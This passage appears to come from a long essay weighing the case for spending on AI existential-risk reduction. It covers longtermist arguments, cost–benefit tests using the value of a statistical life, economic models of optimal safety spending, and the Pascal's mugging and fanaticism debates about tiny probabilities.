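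Another premise is that future people count as much as present people. Parents may put their own children first, and some philosophers think we may likewise favour our contemporaries over people in the distant future. This objection succeeds only if the preference is very strong. If each future life counts for a thousandth of a present one, 10²⁴ future lives still count as much as 10²¹ present ones.

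Discounting for time weakens the argument far more. If a life's value falls by 1% for each year in the future it is lived, a life in a thousand years counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today, and the whole future is worth only about a hundred years at the present population. Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount defeats their argument. They reply that nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting, because a person's suffering is just as bad if it happens later. Economists are more divided. In one survey of discounting specialists, 38% agreed that this discount rate should be zero.

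### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, accepts these three moral premises for the sake of argument but questions how long the future will last. He uses a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of human extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which is 4*v* if the risk is 20% per century and 999*v* if it is 0.1%.

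Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of all the centuries after it. Multiplying the two gives

(*f* × *r*) × (*v*/*r*) = *f* × *v*.

The value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk does not depend on how large the risk is. Removing half of it is worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20% or 2%, and removing all of it is worth one century. In a very dangerous world there is more risk to remove, but the people we save will probably have few descendants, because another catastrophe will soon kill them.

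Thorstad tries to recover the larger values by changing the model. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first, a 10% cut in this century's 20% risk is still worth only half of the present century. If value grows with the square of time instead, the cut is worth 4.5 times the present century. A third change, which applies the 10% cut to every future century, makes it worth only five-ninths of a century.

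Reducing existential risk can have very high expected value if humanity is in a "time of perils", meaning a short period of high risk followed by lasting safety. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.01% per century afterward, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human existence. That value falls to 1.6 centuries if the later risk is 1% per century, and to about three if the later risk stays at 0.01% but the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries. Thorstad doubts that humanity is in such a period. People who think present risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids but much less from hostile AI. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but each country has an incentive to leave the spending to others.

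There are two good replies to this argument. First, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI would itself end the dangerous period by managing other risks, which is a major omission in a debate about AI. Second, longtermists do not need to be confident that the risk will fall. If someone gives just a 1% credence to two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of one in a million per century, that possibility alone makes a 10% cut in risk worth about 160 centuries. Thorstad's argument therefore rules out astronomical value only for people who are nearly certain that the risk will stay high.

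A high continuing risk of extinction does not rule out action. If the risk is 20% per century and 10 billion people live in each century, the expected number of future lives is 50 billion. Greaves and MacAskill's one-in-100,000 reduction in extinction risk would then save 500,000 expected lives for $1 billion, or one for every $2,000. AI safety would be about twice as good a use of money as malaria nets, compared with 40 trillion times as good on their main estimate.

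### Counting only people alive today

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. Suppose people will pay $1,000 on average to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying. Ten thousand of them would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now sets this value at $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 dollars.

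If each American life is valued at a round $10 million, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, and a policy that cut the risk of everyone dying by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $3.4 trillion. Spending $100 billion would break even if it cut the risk by about 3 in 100,000. At the official value per life, the benefit of the 0.1-point cut rises to $4.8 trillion and the break-even point falls to about 2 in 100,000. This pricing only makes sense for small changes in risk, because nobody could pay $3.4 quadrillion, which is more than a century of American output.

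Shulman and Thornley apply the test to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, so each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in one. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range in 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They then discount this benefit at 7% a year, the highest standard rate, as if governments paid all the costs immediately and saw no benefit for ten years. The benefit falls to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans alive today.

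They consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the reduction. With that figure, a life valued at $11.8 million, and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

These assumptions about money are cautious, but the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is another judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They don't separately estimate how much the AI spending, which is up to $10 billion of the budget, would reduce the risk. Most of the money is for biosecurity, and they argue that those measures would be worthwhile even if they only prevented pandemics like Covid-19. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk of global catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000.

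A policy can pass this test without being the best use of the money. If the package cuts the risk of a catastrophe that kills five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, it saves an expected five million lives worldwide, at $80,000 each. Malaria nets save a life for a twentieth of that. Someone who cares equally about everyone now alive, and only about them, should prefer to fund nets as long as they stay that cheap. A government whose first duty is to its own citizens can reasonably prefer the package.

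### How much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates the best amount to spend on safety, assuming that someone will build advanced AI. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a risk of extinction that they face once, after ten years. He starts with a risk of 1% and assumes that no amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%. Spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. He values a life at $10 million and gives no weight to future generations.

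In the model, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If the risk starts at 0.5%, the optimal share is 8.3%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, it is 5.9%. Adding one future generation the size of the present population raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran the model ten million times, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

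The simple test gives a very different answer from the same inputs. Spending a year's GDP reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 to each American at $10 million a life. But it costs about $85,000 per American, more than three times as much. The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the model, in which people give up income for ten years but only one year of that sacrifice is counted against the value of their lives. If we count all ten years, the best amount to spend in the main case is zero, and the initial risk would have to exceed about 2.4% before any spending was worthwhile. The same mismatch inflates the results of the random runs.

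So Jones's headline figures are not good evidence for spending several per cent of GDP. His inputs do show that the case for spending depends heavily on how much it costs to reduce the risk. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth $34 trillion to Americans if each life is valued at $10 million. The cost of removing it would be about $1 trillion on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, at most $4 trillion on Shulman and Thornley's, and roughly $115 trillion in Jones's main case. Nobody has measured this cost, and people who agree entirely about the danger can disagree about spending because they assume different costs.

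### The benefits of AI forgone

A research grant costs only money, but slowing AI down also delays any benefits it would bring. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. In its simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Jones asks how long people should use the AI before stopping.

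As people become richer, another year of life becomes more valuable to them relative to another year of growth. Jones calculates that Americans now value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. If AI brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, they should keep using it until that ratio reaches ten, the growth rate divided by the risk. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, they should continue for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If consumption loses its value faster, so that wellbeing has a ceiling however rich people become, one version of the model has them stop after four and a half years, 57% richer and having accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

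At a risk of 2% a year, the target ratio is 10 ÷ 2, or five. Americans have already passed it, so they should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, and the useful result is that the answer changes sharply between them. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an extension of his model on the Effective Altruism Forum, allows for a pause to work on safety and for economic growth without advanced AI. The possibility of such growth weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

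Medical progress is a stronger reason to develop AI quickly than higher consumption is, because lives saved from disease can be compared directly with lives lost in a catastrophe. Jones finds that if AI greatly reduces mortality, even large existential risks can be worth taking.

Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives on balance depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe and how many deaths from other causes AI would prevent. Shulman and Thornley cite projections that 6.45% of Americans will die of other causes in the next decade, or about 0.65% a year. On a rough calculation, if AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to about 220,000 more American deaths. The delay would then save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.065 percentage points. If AI would prevent nearly all those deaths, the delay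 would have to cut the risk by about 0.65 points. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a year of extra safety work would remove a twentieth of it, expects a reduction of 0.5 points. That person should support the delay if AI would prevent a tenth of the deaths and oppose it if AI would prevent nearly all of them. Counting years of life instead of lives would favour the delay somewhat more, because most people who die of disease are old.

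### Measures that backfire, and rival risks

Precautions can also increase the danger. If a rule has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, it cuts the risk by 0.02 points in expectation. That is still worth $680 billion to Americans, so a policy can be worth adopting despite a large chance of backfiring. But if the two chances are reversed, the policy does harm in expectation even if it costs nothing.

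Greaves and MacAskill, for example, offer asteroid defence as a relatively robust way to reduce extinction risk. Thorstad notes that Ord and others who worry about extinction oppose research into deflecting asteroids, because the technology would have military and mining uses and might be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. The objection doesn't apply to searching for asteroids, which accounts for most of the expected cost. AI safety work doesn't divide so cleanly into harmless and risky parts. The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have suggested that it may be best to accelerate growth to get through a dangerous period sooner, which is nearly the opposite of what most advocates of early action want.

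Greaves and MacAskill reply that work on AI safety seems more likely to succeed than to backfire. That seems right for research on how to control AI systems, but less obviously right for restrictions on development, whose effects depend on how competitors respond. Greaves and MacAskill also give an example of how trying to improve the distant future could do harm. Longtermists in the Middle Ages, they suggest, might have tried to do it by spreading Christianity through violence.

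Extinction would mean the loss of as many future lives if a pandemic caused it as if AI did, so the choice between working on one or the other depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk. In Greaves and MacAskill's figures, AI work is 5,000 times as effective as pandemic preparedness and more than three million times as effective as asteroid detection. However, the evidence is weaker for the work that ranks higher. Astronomers can estimate how many large asteroids they have missed, while the AI figure comes from the judgement that $1 billion would prevent 1% of catastrophes. AI work would still rank first if its effectiveness were overestimated a thousandfold, but the ranking gives little indication of how likely such an error is.

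The benefits of different measures also overlap. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak ends in existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the chance of escape would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, and so would an early-warning system that halved the chance of an outbreak becoming catastrophic. But if the warning system were already in place, safer laboratories would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. Adding up the benefits of several AI policies, each calculated as if it were the only one, will therefore overstate what they achieve together.

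### Which policies pass

Counting only Americans now alive, at $10 million each, and ignoring discounting, a policy has to cut the risk of everyone dying by at least the following amount:

| Policy | Cost | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| A decade of AI safety research | $10 billion | 3 in a million |
| A large programme of testing and oversight | $100 billion | 3 in 100,000 |
| A rule that reduces GDP by 1% for one year | $290 billion | 9 in 100,000 |
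| A year's delay, if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | 220,000 lives | 65 in 100,000 |
| Spending 5% of GDP every year for ten years | $14.5 trillion | 4 in 1,000 |
| A year's delay, if AI would prevent nearly all deaths | 2.2 million lives | 6.5 in 1,000 |

Someone who puts the risk at 1% should support the $100 billion programme if it would remove at least one three-hundredth of that risk. At a risk of 0.1%, it would have to remove about one thirtieth, which is demanding but not absurd. If the risk is one in a million, even the research isn't worth funding, because removing the entire risk would be worth less than the research costs. The case for research and testing therefore holds across most published estimates of the risk, even without counting future generations, provided that these measures reduce the risk at least slightly more than they increase it. The case for a long delay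 requires a high estimate of the risk and a good reason to think that the extra time would reduce it substantially.

Under strong longtermism, with no discounting and a long future, every policy in the table passes if it reduces the risk of extinction at all, and so do much harsher policies. Shulman and Thornley suggest that a government acting on this view would build self-sufficient underground colonies, pay researchers to abandon slightly risky technologies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund this. They think voters would never tolerate it, and that longtermists should ask governments only for policies that pass an ordinary cost–benefit test. They argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the most effective measures already pass and each further one adds less. People who care about the distant future could still persuade their fellow citizens to pay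 for something extra. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, Shulman and Thornley think the resulting $1.65 billion a year would be enough to build extensive refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could begin to rebuild.

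## Is the AI argument a Pascal's mugging?

When the stakes are large enough, expected-value reasoning justifies almost any precaution, however unlikely it is to help. Critics take this as a sign that something is wrong with the reasoning, and they compare the case for early action on AI to Pascal's wager, a seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, or to Pascal's mugging, a modern thought experiment based on it.

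### From the wager to the mugging

The mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that if God exists, believers gain an infinite reward, and if God does not exist, they lose only some finite pleasures. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite, so it doesn't matter how unlikely God's existence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* entry counts this among the earliest uses of decision theory. A standard objection is that other gods are possible too. In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, on the blog Thing of Things, Ozy Brennan imagines a God of Atheism who hides to test people's scepticism and punishes believers. If that god also has a positive probability, atheism also offers an infinite expected reward, and the calculation no longer favours belief.

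*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) poses the problem without infinities. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, all threes, about 7.6 trillion layers high. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still, but it takes only a few symbols to write. This matters because one formal version of Occam's razor makes a hypothesis less probable the longer its shortest description is. Adding an arrow barely lengthens the description, so the number of threatened deaths grows much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky was confident that he should not pay but could not say which principle justified refusing. He worried that an AI built to follow the calculation would pay.

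In the dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal gives him a 1-in-1,000 chance of keeping his word. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the value, and Pascal sensibly replies that he is much less likely to receive the larger sum. The mugger then claims magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has them, and would use them to keep any promise, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days, and he values the wallet's contents at only one, so he hands it over.

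Pascal's mistake, if he makes one, is to drop a good defence. When the mugger offered livres, Pascal lowered his credence as the promise grew, but he then agreed to a single credence for every promise before hearing how large it would be. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry describes a rule that restores the defence by assuming a chance of roughly 1 in 10ⁿ that any given person can affect 10ⁿ people. The mugger then gains nothing by naming a bigger number. The rule can only be a starting point, because some people, such as presidents with nuclear weapons, plainly can affect billions, and good evidence has to be able to overcome the low starting probability.

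### The charge against AI-risk arguments

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Several people told him that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk mattered more than global poverty, because 10⁵² future lives might depend on it. In an article excerpted in *My expected value is bigger than yours* (Ball, 2021), Matthews objected that this logic could "defend just about anything", including giving $10 to a wizard.

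His objection is strongest against an argument whose conclusion would survive almost any change in the evidence, such as Bostrom's calculation, which multiplies a 10⁻²⁰ cut in risk by 10⁵⁰ expected lives. The number of lives is so large that nothing anyone could plausibly discover about AI would change the recommendation. Nobody can check the decisive steps either, since they concern a loss of control that has never happened. Someone who expects the world to end in a different way could also use the same 10⁵⁰ lives to argue for the same funding.

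In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (Pluralistic, 2026), the writer Cory Doctorow objects to an argument that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made when they shared a stage in Montreal. Bengio insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow doesn't think current techniques will lead to intelligence at all, and he asks, "how do you know when you've lost?" Someone who predicts a catastrophe can always say that it is still to come. But the $1.4 trillion that he says people have already spent, and the further $2–3 trillion he says OpenAI's Sam Altman wants, are for building AI, not for guarding against it. The sponsors of a precaution such as a ten-year testing programme could say in advance which results would persuade them to close it.

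One way to tell whether an argument is a mugging is to lower the probability and see whether the recommendation changes. The calculation that counted only living Americans passes this test, because it stops favouring even safety research when the risk falls to one in a million. Bostrom's calculation fails because its recommendation stays the same. The blogger Scott Alexander says in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) that people worried about AI mostly agree that such reasoning is shaky and seldom use it. He may be right, but Matthews was not attacking a straw man, because he was answering a published calculation and people who had repeated it to him.

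### Small probabilities that people already act on

When Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely human extinction was within ten years, they gave answers such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. Nobody made the mugger's argument that the chance was one in a sextillion but the future was large enough to make up for it. These people chose their jobs partly because they believe in the danger, so their answers are a poor guide to its size, but they are good evidence that the argument these people accept isn't the mugger's. Brennan's own estimate is about 1%, roughly the chance that a person has red hair.

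Yudkowsky pointed out in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009) that a large payoff is not in itself a flaw in an argument. Pascal's wager is weak because the probability may be tiny and because rival gods offer the same reward. People nevertheless kept using Pascal's name loosely. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) criticizes a "bastardized version" of Pascal's mugging that covers any argument with a low probability and huge stakes.

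Societies routinely guard against risks far below 1%. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so a typical flight has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of an engine failure, and a less than one in a million chance of a fatal crash caused by one. Airliners still have at least two engines, and pilots practise for engine failures in simulators and plan for one before each take-off. Skipping this plan on a single flight would add much less than one in a million to the chance of a crash, but few passengers would consider the planning a case of Pascal's mugging.

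Engineers inspect buildings even though perhaps one in a million collapses each year. Governments pay astronomers to look for asteroids big enough to threaten humanity, though the chance that one hits Earth in a given century is between one in a million and one in ten million. Some of these precautions may be excessive, but a critic would have to show that by comparing their costs with their benefits rather than by dismissing all one-in-a-million risks. These examples don't support acting on a probability of 10⁻²⁰, which is a hundred trillion times smaller than one in a million.

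### The probability of making a difference

The argument for acting on AI risk could still be a Pascal's mugging even if the risk of catastrophe is 10%, because the relevant probability is the chance that acting makes a difference. Suppose astronomers announce that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, and a stranger in an alley offers to deflect it in return for your wallet. The danger is real and very large, but paying him would still be absurd, because the chance that your wallet affects the outcome is tiny.

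That difference depends heavily on who is acting. Suppose the risk is 10%, the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, and there are two ways of reducing it:

| | One person's contribution | A government programme |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in risk | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |
| Risk afterwards | 9.9999999% | 9.9% |
| Expected lives saved | 8 | 8 million |

The government's chance of averting the catastrophe is a thousand times larger than the one-in-a-million risks that airlines and engineers take seriously. The individual is less likely to avert it than to win the Powerball jackpot with one ticket. Philosophers debate whether such a small chance should count in full, under the name of fanaticism. If it does, the individual's eight expected lives are worth about $32,000, which is what it would cost to save eight lives with malaria nets. The contribution is then a bargain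 if it takes a $1,000 donation, but a bad use of a career if the person could instead have earned and donated more than $32,000.

A full-time researcher's chance of averting an AI catastrophe may be far higher than one in a billion. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, and that a team of five would raise the chance of making it safe by 0.3 percentage points. The team would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points, or 6 in 100,000 per member. These inputs are guesses, and a sceptic could reasonably cut the result a hundredfold, but it would still be close to one in a million.

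Small contributions can also add up. If a million people each cut the risk by one in a billion, together they cut it by one in a thousand, as much as the government programme does. If they all refuse because their individual chances are negligible, the whole benefit is lost. Small risks add up in the same way. If not looking makes crossing a road a hundred times as dangerous, each such crossing carries roughly an 8-in-a-million chance of injury. Someone who did this once a day for 70 years would have nearly a one-in-five chance of being hurt. The *Pascal's mugging* entry gives the example of an extinction risk of 1 in 100 per century, which is the same as a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute.

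Payments to Bostrom's mugger do not add up in this way. If a million people gave him their wallets, the chance that he had magic powers would still be about one in a quadrillion, and if he had none, every wallet would be wasted. So it helps to ask how likely everyone's combined effort is to succeed. Someone who thinks a serious worldwide effort could remove a tenth of the risk from AI has no reason to call a small contribution to it a mugging, though someone who thinks the whole effort is almost certainly futile does have a reason to call it one.

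Voting is the usual comparison. In an election with *n* voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is very roughly between 1/*n* and 10/*n*, depending on how close the race is. With ten million voters, the low end is one in ten million. If the better party would bring each of ten million citizens a benefit worth $1,000, a vote for it is worth $1,000 to the country in expectation, though only a hundredth of a cent to the voter. A smaller probability does not always give a weaker reason to act. Doubling the electorate, for example, halves the chance of deciding the election but doubles the number of people who benefit, so the vote's expected value to the country stays the same.

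Voters, however, know that officials will count their votes and which side each vote helps, whereas a safety researcher may contribute nothing or may help companies release dangerous systems sooner. The comparison with voting shows that a tiny chance of making a difference can be worth taking, but it gives no reason to believe any particular estimate of that chance.

### Tiny probabilities and unsupported ones

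Many sceptics who talk of Pascal's mugging would still object if told that the probability is 10%, because they oppose basing laws on reasoning that no record of similar events supports. Pascal's wager is a natural comparison for them because it is an argument for changing how one lives that includes no evidence that God exists.

A probability can be large and still lack support. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how readers would react if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years. Nobody would act on that number without seeing the evidence. The chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, by contrast, is tiny but well supported, because scientists can estimate it from thousands of smaller impacts and the relationship between asteroid size and impact frequency. So replying that the probability of AI catastrophe isn't tiny answers the Pascal's mugging objection, but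 not the objection that the number is made up.

Matthews made both complaints in 2015. He wrote that he could not tell whether a $1,000 donation to AI safety would cut the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ or by something nearer 10⁻⁶⁶, and that only the first would make it worthwhile. Alexander replied by illustrating how small 10⁻⁶⁶ is. He imagined a researcher who, within moments, is sucked up by a tornado, struck by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists, on the day of a tied election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders, having just won the lottery twice. Multiplying rough probabilities for these events gave him 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's lower figure. So even without data, a person cannot reasonably choose any number they like. But Alexander's reply only rules out absurdly low figures. It doesn't show that the right one is 1%, and a donor who relied on 10⁻¹⁷ would still be reasoning as Pascal does when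 he is mugged.

Matthews has since changed his mind, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it is now "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" to dismiss AI. He now works for the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, which he had once profiled and whose staff include people worried about AI. He cites forecasts from this community that did well, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026. By April 2026 the total was on course for $650–700 billion.

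That track record supports the early steps of the chain, that companies would build very capable systems and have strong incentives to do so. It is much weaker evidence about whether people will lose control of those systems. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point with a forecaster whose excellent record on elections gives us no reason to believe a prediction of an alien landing. AI investment and AI takeover are more closely related than elections and aliens, so the successful forecasts should count for something, though Matthews still thinks this kind of speculation is "fraught with difficulties".

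### Many muggers

A person who pays one mugger because of a story will soon meet others. The next may promise more, and another may warn that paying the first two will cause the disaster they describe. Nobody can satisfy them all, so anyone who takes AI risk seriously needs a reason to listen to the AI argument rather than the others.

Brennan answers that comparable claims are rare. People who develop malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries don't say that their work might kill everyone. People who work on nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens sometimes do, and Brennan thinks governments should regulate those technologies carefully too. A sceptic can reply that AI companies have a commercial motive to make their products sound powerful, and Doctorow suspects that talk of intelligent AI is at worst "a cynical marketing ploy". That motive is a good reason to discount what the companies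 say, but it applies much less to academics and former employees who have nothing to sell.

The harder version of the objection involves claims that point in opposite directions. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a descendant of Pascal choosing between two shops. The mugger warns him that the road to one of them passes a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies that this shop has calming blue packaging and its rival has aggressive orange, so supporting the blue shop might keep a future leader from making a rash decision. He hopes the two stories cancel out. The mugger answers that they are unlikely to be *exactly* equally probable, and that with the whole future at stake, even the slightest difference in probability should decide where he shops.

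The mugger is right on his own assumptions. Suppose that one story has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true and the opposite story is 10% less likely, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶. Balfour's characters expect ten quadrillion future people if humanity survives, so choosing the right shop saves one life in expectation. If only the eight billion people now alive count, it saves less than a millionth of a life, which is too little to affect Pascal's choice. Opposite stories that roughly cancel can therefore be ignored when billions of lives are at stake, but not when quadrillions are.

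Opposing claims cancel exactly only if there is no more reason to believe one than the other. Leaving home a minute late might, through a long series of accidents, lead to the birth of a great peacemaker or of a tyrant, and nobody has any evidence about which is more likely. A mugger's threat, however, is evidence in favour of paying, though very weak evidence. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that paying might be as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, and another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

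People on each side of a disagreement about AI policy usually have specific reasons for their view. Restricting development, for example, might give safety researchers more time, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead. Evidence such as how quickly safety research is progressing and how far behind the less careful developers are can make one of these outcomes much more probable than the other. The two possibilities therefore do not cancel out merely because they are speculative and favor opposite policies.

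Choosing among many speculative options does call for extra caution. Someone who picks the project with the highest estimated value out of a hundred uncertain ones has probably overestimated its value, and the error is likely to be larger when the estimates are less reliable. Brennan applies this problem, known as the optimiser's curse, to plans with a one-in-a-sextillion chance of improving the far future. It also affects AI policies with much better odds, so an advocate who has chosen the most promising of many proposals should expect it to achieve less than estimated.

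## Should tiny probabilities count in proportion to their stakes?

Someone who maximises expected value has to pay Bostrom's mugger, because doubling a payoff always makes up for halving its probability. Philosophers call the general view *fanaticism*. It says that for any finite value *v* and any probability *p* above zero, however small, there is a finite value *V* so large that a chance *p* of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than *v* for certain. Maximising expected value leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be, because any *V* above *v*/*p* is large enough.

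*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bednets, which will certainly save one life, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research will almost certainly fail, but it might one day allow a vast number of blissful lives. Fanaticism implies that if this number is large enough, the donor should fund the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive but accepts it because he thinks every way of avoiding it is worse.

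### Good trades that end badly

The main reason to take fanaticism seriously is a puzzle in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one with a 99.9% chance of ten years. The trade seems well worth the risk. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

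The size of the cut makes no difference to the puzzle. If each trade lowers the chance of winning by 1% of its current value, the chance falls like this:

| Trades accepted | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 229 | 10% |
| 688 | 0.1% |
| 1,375 | 1 in a million |
| 2,000 | 2 in a billion |

Each trade reduces the remaining chance of winning by the same small fraction and multiplies the prize by ten, so it is hard to say where a sensible person would stop.

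Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond. The first is to be reckless and accept every trade, which amounts to fanaticism. The second is to be timid and at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of winning, no matter how much larger the prize becomes. The third is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Each ticket can then be better than the one before, even though the last is not better than the first. A person with such preferences might pay a little for every trade, then pay again to get the original ticket back, and so lose money for nothing. Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, question transitivity, but most of this debate is between the reckless and the timid.

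Timidity seems reasonable when the prize is more years of one's own life, since few people see much difference between 10¹⁰⁰ years and 10¹⁰¹. Tomi Francis, in a *Summary* of the paper, points out that timidity is much harder to defend when the prize is other people's lives. Each trade then multiplies the expected number of lives saved by almost ten, and the extra people have as much at stake as the original ones.

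Timid people also have to let remote events influence their choices. Suppose a timid person prefers a 50.1% chance of saving a million lives to a 50% chance of saving any larger number. Suppose also that a million people in another galaxy have a 50% chance of surviving, whatever anyone here does. The timid person can either save a trillion people here in the cases where the distant million survive, or save a million people here in 0.1% of cases, all of them cases where the distant million die. Counting everyone, the choice is between a 50% chance of slightly more than a trillion survivors and a 50.1% chance of a million, so the timid person has to choose the second option. If the other galaxy were empty, the same person would be choosing between a 50% chance of saving a trillion people and a 0.1% chance of saving a million, and would surely choose the first.

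Recklessness also leads to problems in gambles with no upper limit on the prize. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 lives saved if that happens on the first flip, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so the total is infinite. A reckless person therefore prefers the gamble to any prize it could yield, and would give up a billion lives they had already won to play again.

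Reckless people also become obsessed with infinite payoffs. If they prefer a tiny chance of a huge finite payoff to a sure good, they must also prefer the same chance of an infinite payoff. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a reckless future civilisation that is almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and is right. It would still spend nearly everything on research into producing infinite value rather than on building a utopia, and it would never become certain enough to stop.

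### The dispute between Wilkinson and Russell

The usual objection to fanaticism is that it seems absurd. Wilkinson answers that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, some participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, mock jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. People who treat 1% as zero are probably unreliable judges of what to do when the probability is one in a billion. This weakens the objection but doesn't show that fanaticism is true.

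His positive case includes a dilemma about scale. Suppose that no payoff, however large, makes a one-in-a-billion chance better than saving a thousand lives for certain. If a large enough payoff could still make that chance better than some smaller sure good, such as saving one life, then multiplying every value in that comparison by a thousand reverses the verdict, although the odds and the proportions between the payoffs stay the same. If no payoff could, then the chance is no better than even the most trivial sure benefit. In that case, there must be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as you like, such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as saving any number of lives at the lower one.

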